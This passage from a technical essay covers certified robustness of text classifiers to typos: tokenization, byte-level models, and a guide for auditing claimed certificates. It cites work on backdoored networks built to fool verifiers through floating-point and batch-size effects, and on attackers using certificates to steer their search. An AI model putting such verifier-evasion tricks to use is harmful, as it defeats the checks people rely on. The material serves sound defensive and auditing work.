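Fixed groups avoid the threshold but fail on insertions, like the forced cuts every 20 bytes considered earlier. In groups of four characters, the example sentence becomes

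the␣ / bost / on␣o / ffic / e␣cl / osed.

Replacing t with f changes only the second group. Inserting another s gives

the␣ / boss / ton␣ / offi / ce␣c / lose / d,

and only the first group remains the same.

A compromise would be to restrict the boundary predictor's input to the last w bytes. One substituted or inserted byte could then change at most w boundary decisions, and all later boundaries would stay at the same places in the text. This would bound the change in the segmentation but not in the vectors, which would still depend on all earlier bytes. It would also make the predictor less flexible, and the effect on accuracy is unknown.

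### Accuracy and robustness to typos

Recent papers disagree about whether byte-level models match subword models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (April 2026) states that byte-level models "consistently struggle to match" the training efficiency and task performance of subword models. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (May 2026) reports that a byte-level model with 680 million parameters outperformed a Llama 3.2 model with 1.5 billion. Parameter counts alone are not enough to compare the two kinds of model, because a byte-level model runs some of its layers many more times for the same text.

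The second paper also reports better accuracy on altered text. Its five tests drop characters, repeat characters, capitalise everything, randomise case, or use "antspeak" (capital letters separated by spaces). Such tests suit byte-level models, because capital letters and extra spaces break almost every familiar subword. The average score across them is weak evidence of how well a model handles a single misspelled word in otherwise normal text.

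In *TokSuite*'s more controlled comparison, however, the byte-level model lost more accuracy under English typos than the model with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer. The test was small, but it does not support the idea that reading bytes is enough to make a model robust.

Korean offers clearer evidence for smaller units. Its characters are syllable blocks made of letters called jamo, and *KOMBO* (2026) compares models that read subwords, characters or jamo. The models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with typo rates from 0% to 40%. Models with larger units were highly vulnerable to typos, while accuracy fell more gradually for models that read characters or jamo. The advantage of *KOMBO*'s own jamo model over the previous best model grew as the typo rate increased. Koreans type one jamo at a time, so a model that reads jamo can preserve more of a mistyped syllable than one that treats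 the syllable as a single symbol.

Access to individual letters also doesn't guarantee that a model can use them well. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), one byte-level model scored 70.9% on a spelling task, but 28.0% on deleting characters, 21.8% on substituting them, 12.4% on inserting them and 6.4% on swapping them. These tasks measure whether a model can carry out an edit, whereas a classifier needs to give the same answer after someone else has made the edit.

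Changing the training data can improve robustness without changing the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues measured how much a model's output shifts when noise corrupts 10% of the text. Training on text with character noise reduced the shift under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17 on their measure. Training on text with missing words reduced it by the same amount, even though the model was not trained on typos. This suggests that some of the robustness attributed to byte-level input comes from training that an ordinary subword model could also receive.

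### Building token vectors from their spelling

Other methods keep the subword tokenizer but compute each token's vector from its letters. Char2Subword (2021) trains a small character-level module to replace the table of subword vectors in a pretrained model. Tokens with similar spellings can then get similar vectors, which an ordinary table does not ensure.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds each token's vector from its bytes and their positions. A substitution inside a token leaves most of these byte–position pairs unchanged. In a test with 110 pairs of correct and misspelled prompts, a model using these vectors kept its top prediction more often than one with ordinary token vectors. The test used a small model and only one training run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

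Both models in that test used GPT-2's tokenizer, so typos lengthened their input by the same factor of 1.08. The tokenizer still splits a misspelled word into pieces, and changing the token vectors cannot restore the original number of positions. Grouping the variants of a word by token count, as described earlier, would solve the length problem, and vectors based on spelling might then narrow the boxes in an interval proof by bringing the variants within each group closer together. Nobody appears to have tested this combination for certification.

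### Getting byte probabilities from a subword model

A subword language model can also be converted into one that predicts bytes, without retraining. The probability that a text begins with a certain string is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that produce the string, including those whose last token extends past its end.

Suppose the model's first token is "low" with probability 0.30, "lo" with probability 0.10 and "l" with probability 0.05. No other token begins with l. After "lo", the next token starts with w half the time. After "l", it is "ow" with probability 0.2 and "o" with probability 0.2, and after "l" and "o", the next token starts with w half the time. Then

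Pr[text begins with "lo"] = 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.42,

Pr[text begins with "low"] = 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.365.

Dividing the second by the first gives an 87% probability that w follows "lo". A real vocabulary has too many combinations to list, so practical methods search for the most probable ones or use a transducer, such as the one from GPT-2 tokens to bytes described earlier.

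Converting a token-level model to a byte-level one is useful when a prompt ends in the middle of a word, because the model can complete the token instead of treating the fragment as finished. It also makes models with different vocabularies comparable, since they all assign probabilities to the same bytes.

Converting a subword model into a character-level one by summing over token sequences changes its robustness very little. If a prompt contains "bosfon" instead of "boston", the sum covers only token sequences that spell "bosfon", and the network still computes its answer from those fragments. As with averaging over different splits, the result for "boston" places no limit on the result for "bosfon".

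### Certificates for large byte-level transformers

Searches of the literature on Lipschitz bounds and edit-distance certificates up to October 2026 found no deterministic certificate, other than enumeration, for a large byte-level transformer. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

Randomly deleting bytes, as *RS-Del* does, would work with any of these models, including those with learned segments. At a deletion rate of 90%, each copy keeps only a tenth of the bytes, which offsets much of the extra computation that byte-level input requires. It is an open question how well a pretrained byte-level model, after further training on text with these deletions, can classify a short message from a tenth of its letters.

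## Auditing a claimed certificate

Suppose a supplier claims that a spam filter has 60% certified accuracy at a radius of two typos. To check this, an auditor needs the exact perturbation set, the test inputs with the radius certified for each, and the deployed system. Nidhögg identifies each tokenizer file by its SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. A certificate can list such digests for the tokenizer, its settings and the network's weights, so the auditor can confirm that the proof covers the deployed system.

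The audit can then follow a text through that system, from its arrival to the final label.

### Normalization and pre-tokenization

Many systems normalize text before tokenizing it, for example by lowercasing it or replacing unusual Unicode characters. The auditor should check whether the radius counts edits made before or after this step, since an attacker edits the raw text. The Unicode normalization form NFKC replaces the Arabic ligature U+FDFA with 18 characters, so inserting the ligature is one edit to the raw text but 18 to the normalized text.

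Software that strips HTML can cause even larger changes. If an email contains a ">", inserting one "<" earlier may make the software treat everything between them as a tag and delete it. In a proof that starts from the cleaned text, that single insertion would count as hundreds of edits or not be covered at all.

An auditor can test for such faults by inserting every permitted character at several places in sample texts and measuring the edit distance between the cleaned versions of the original and edited texts. This is feasible even for all 1.1 million Unicode characters because it doesn't require running the network.

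The auditor should check whether the proof assumes that an edit never changes where the pre-tokenizer splits the text around a word. Running the pre-tokenizer on every one-edit variant of a few texts shows which edits change the splits. The proof must cover those edits, or the certificate must explicitly exclude them. If it excludes edits to spaces, the auditor should ask what prevents an attacker from making them.

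### Is the tokenizer in the proof the one in use?

The two procedures for applying merge rules can produce different tokens. The first selects the highest-priority applicable rule after every merge, while the second applies a rule until no more matches remain before selecting the next. With the rules ab + a and a + b, in that order of priority, the first procedure splits "abababa" into aba, b, aba, and the second splits it into ab, ab, aba.

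Berglund and van der Merwe named the first procedure after SentencePiece and the second after Hugging Face. But Nidhögg tested Hugging Face's tokenizers library and found that it followed the first procedure. The second describes an older Python version of GPT-2's tokenizer. On 124,160 inputs to irregular rule lists, in which some rules need parts that no earlier rule builds, the two procedures disagreed 37 times, and the library matched the first every time. On 64,000 inputs to regular lists, both procedures and the library agreed.

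A test on 3,000 random inputs would miss disagreements this rare (37 in 124,160) about 41% of the time. They also matter beyond contrived merge lists. Llama 3's published list is irregular, so the proof that the two definitions agree does not apply to it.

Llama 3's tokenizer also skips the merge rules when a whole piece is already in the vocabulary, and outputs that piece as one token. For 588 vocabulary entries, the merge rules alone would leave three or more tokens. A proof based only on those rules would therefore analyse at least three tokens where the network receives one.

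An auditor can expose this fault by running every vocabulary entry through both the model of the tokenizer and the deployed tokenizer and comparing the results. For one-edit certificates, the auditor can also compare the two on every one-edit variant of each word in a sample of texts. The vocabulary test should include the special markers that separate parts of a prompt, because some libraries convert text that spells out a marker into the marker itself, and one inserted character could complete that spelling.

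### When a typo cuts off the end of a text

Most networks have a maximum input length, and the software usually discards any tokens beyond it. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and a customer review fills it exactly. The review mentions "boston" in its first line and ends with the words "not recommended", which are one token each. A typo turns "boston" into "bosfon", which adds two tokens:

| Tokens the network receives | Original | With the typo |
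|---|---|---|
| near the start | boston | bo, ##sf, ##on |
| at the end | … not, recommended | … |
| total | 512 | 512 |

The typo removed the two words that determine the label. A proof that covers only the changed word and the shift of the later words doesn't account for this removal. The token edit distance is 5 instead of 3, because the two lost tokens count as deletions.

The reverse can happen when a text is longer than the limit. If an edit reduces the number of tokens, the network receives words that were previously cut off.

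Truncation can at most double the token edit distance. Suppose the full token sequences are d edits apart. Then at most d edits turn the tokens kept from the original into the corresponding stretch of the edited sequence. Those edits change the length by at most d, so trimming or extending that stretch to the token limit takes at most d more. A certificate that converts token edits to character edits must therefore use twice the usual amplification factor, unless every permitted variant of the text fits within the limit.

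Enumeration avoids this problem, and so does randomized smoothing if it deletes characters before truncating the text. If the software truncates the text to 2,000 characters before deleting some of them, one inserted character can push another out, so a single edit counts as two and the radius must be halved.

A suitable test uses texts with exactly the maximum number of tokens, one fewer, and many more. The auditor makes edits near the start that change the token count, then checks which tokens at the end of the text reach the network.

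### Padding, batches and rounding

Software often processes several texts as a batch and pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The network should ignore these tokens, but a missing or incorrect mask lets them affect the output. The label of one text could then depend on the length of another. A typo that adds tokens also changes how much padding a text needs. An auditor can detect the fault by running the same text alone and in a batch with longer texts, then checking whether the scores differ by more than rounding error.

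Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most verification methods model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses limited precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating point, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but gives 1 in 64-bit. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware, software library and batch size.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can defeat a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a few artificial neurons to a handwritten-digit classifier to create backdoors triggered by the computing environment. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size increased from 1 to 10,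 on the same type of hardware with the same software. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed at least two of the backdoors.

These networks were built to deceive, and nothing suggests that an ordinary text classifier behaves this way. The risk of deception is greatest when the same supplier provides both the network and the certificate. For ordinary networks, the danger is a tiny margin: if the proof guarantees only that the winning score stays 0.000001 ahead, rounding could reverse the order. An auditor can run sample texts in both the deployed environment and the one used for the proof, and compare the score differences between the two with the guaranteed margins. This can expose a problem but can't rule one out. Szász and colleagues conclude that a sound proof must follow the deployed system's exact order of operations, precision and rounding.

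The same caution applies to enumeration. An exhaustive check run on a GPU in batches of 1,000 does not strictly prove anything about a service that processes one message at a time on a CPU.

### Testing the verifier with a planted error

Verification programs have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs inside the permitted region that receive the wrong label. Any verifier that certifies such a case is wrong, and three established verifiers did so. The errors in two of them came from a shared software package that assumed averaging windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

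Verification researchers have since adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of tasks that all have counterexamples, so a "verified" answer probably indicates a bug.

An auditor can do the same with text by training a small classifier of the same design to give one label to "the boston office closed" and another to "the bosfon office closed", then running the complete certification procedure on the first sentence. If it reports a radius of 1, the procedure has an error. This tests the edit list, the tokenizer model and the bounds together. It also helps to plant other errors at the weak points described above, such as an edit to a space or a typo that pushes a word past the length limit.

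With randomized smoothing, the base classifier may fail on a planted typo such as "bosfon" while the vote over shortened copies remains correct. A certificate for the vote can be valid despite that failure, so a planted typo does not test smoothing in the same way.

### Checks for randomized smoothing

An auditor first checks whether the deployed system votes. The certificate applies only to the vote, but a company might run the network once on the unaltered text to save money. The auditor can test for this by finding texts on which the single run and the vote disagree, then submitting them to the service.

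The number of copies in the deployed vote also matters, because the certificate concerns the exact score and the service only estimates it. In the earlier example with a 90% deletion rate, the winning label's guaranteed score was 0.54 after five edits. If the score falls that low and there are two labels, a vote of 100 copies gives the wrong answer about 18% of the time. With 1,000 copies, this drops to about 0.5%. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies for predictions in its main results but only 100 when testing attacks, to save time.

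The confidence level usually applies to each certificate separately. At 95%, up to 50 of 1,000 certificates may be false on average. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 are correct, each can have an error probability of only 0.005%. This stricter level doesn't always reduce the certified radius. With a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies and a 90% deletion rate, the radius is 6 at either level. With only 100 copies, the stricter level reduces it from 6 to 4.

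Finally, an audit should check how the results count abstentions. If a system abstains on 200 of 1,000 inputs and gives correct, certified answers on 600, its certified accuracy is 60%, not the 75% you get by excluding abstentions. *CERT-ED* reports a prediction with a radius of zero, rather than abstaining, when the prediction and the certificate disagree on the label. In a system that does abstain, an attacker may be able to turn an answer into an abstention with edits inside the certified radius. Whether this matters depends on what happens to the inputs the system abstains on. If a spam filter delivers them, for example, abstaining has the same effect as labelling them legitimate.

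### Searching inside the claimed radius

An auditor can search directly for counterexamples with little effort and without knowing the proof. The auditor edits some certified inputs within the claimed radius and submits the results to the deployed system. If the certificate is deterministic, a single changed answer refutes it.

At a radius of 1, the auditor can usually check every allowed edit. At larger radii, they should combine random edits with the attack methods described earlier, and include edits that are likely to expose a fault in the pipeline.

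A search that finds no harmful edits is weak evidence of robustness. If 3,000 random variants all keep their label, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all variants are harmful. But a 200-character text has about 56 million variants with two edits, so up to 56,000 harmful ones could remain. Directed attacks can also miss counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues kept only counterexamples missed by several strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start.

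The auditor should also check how a published evaluation counts failed attacks. *CERT-ED* counts an attack as failed if it takes more than ten minutes. On satirical news, every attack using one method, Clare, ran out of time, so the accuracy under Clare was 93.2%, the same as without an attack, and is not evidence of robustness.

For smoothing, one changed answer is not enough to refute the claim. The change may come from sampling error in the vote, which a larger vote on the edited text would settle. If the stated error probability is 5%, the certificate may also be one of the few allowed to be false, so an auditor needs to count the false certificates among many. If 25 of 200 are false, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

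### Why two certified accuracies may not be comparable

Consider two invented systems, tested on the same texts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at radius 2 | 72% | 58% |
| Unit of the radius | tokens | characters |
| "closed" becomes "open" | 1 edit, covered | 4 edits, not covered |
| "boston" becomes "bosfon" | 3 edits, not covered | 1 edit, covered |

System A has the higher percentage, but its certificate for "the boston office closed" does not cover this typo. System B's certificate covers the typo but not replacing the last word. Because each certificate covers texts that the other doesn't, the two percentages do not show which system is more robust.

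The same problem arises when two radii use the same unit but cover different edits. *CERT-ED* notes that its radii are not comparable with those of RanMASK, which cover only substitutions. It also examines Text-CRS, a smoothing method that claims to certify robustness to word insertions, deletions or substitutions, one type at a time. *CERT-ED* calculates that the Text-CRS certificates have a radius of zero on any text longer than two words if an adversary can combine all three.

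*CERT-ED* compares methods by certified cardinality, the number of texts that a certificate covers. This measure puts different radii on one scale, but it depends on an assumed vocabulary of 50,265 words. The count also treats every text equally, so a certificate may cover a trillion texts with replaced words and still miss the typo that matters to the user.

A fair comparison tests both systems on the same inputs and the same perturbation set, chosen to reflect the intended use, such as all single-character edits. Existing certificates can sometimes be converted to that set, but a weak result after conversion may only mean that the conversion was too loose. Enumerating every edit in the set gives a better answer where it is feasible.

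### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, not whether the current label is right. An attacker can edit a text until the classifier mislabels it, and the edited text may have its own certificate. The recipient can't tell from the certificate whether anyone has tampered with the text.

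Cullen and colleagues say that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that a text has a certified radius of 3 can skip every change within three edits when searching for a harmful one. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, especially against attacks outside the certified set.

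*CERT-ED* states its guarantee for the text that the system receives, which someone may already have edited. Suppose the system certifies that text at radius 3. If the original is within three edits of it, the system gives the original the same label. An attacker who changed the label must therefore have made more than three edits. The user can rely on this without knowing whether an attack took place.

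Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker keeps within the certified limit, so the disagreement is about whether anything enforces that limit. A person who tampers with a signed contract or a well-known news story can make only a few changes before a reader notices. But a spammer writes the whole message and can rewrite it as often as necessary, so there may be no original to compare it with. A radius of three edits is only a minor obstacle to the spammer.

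Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that it can improve security, but think the way researchers present certificates makes overconfidence likely. Their concern is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not weaken the mathematical guarantee. A supplier could avoid much of the problem by stating the permitted edits next to the radius and reporting the error rate on unedited texts.

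### Checklist

- Which edits does the certificate allow, in what unit, and do they apply to the raw text?
- Do the tokenizer, settings and weights in the proof match the deployed files?
- What happens when an edit moves a pre-tokenizer cut or pushes tokens past the length limit?
- Do padding, batch size or numerical precision change the answer?
- Does the certification procedure reject a classifier with a planted error?
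- If the method is smoothing, does the service vote, with how many copies, and what does it do when it abstains?
- Does any edit inside the claimed radius change the deployed system's answer?
- Do the results being compared use the same perturbation set and the same inputs?
- What stops a real attacker from making more edits than the certificate covers?
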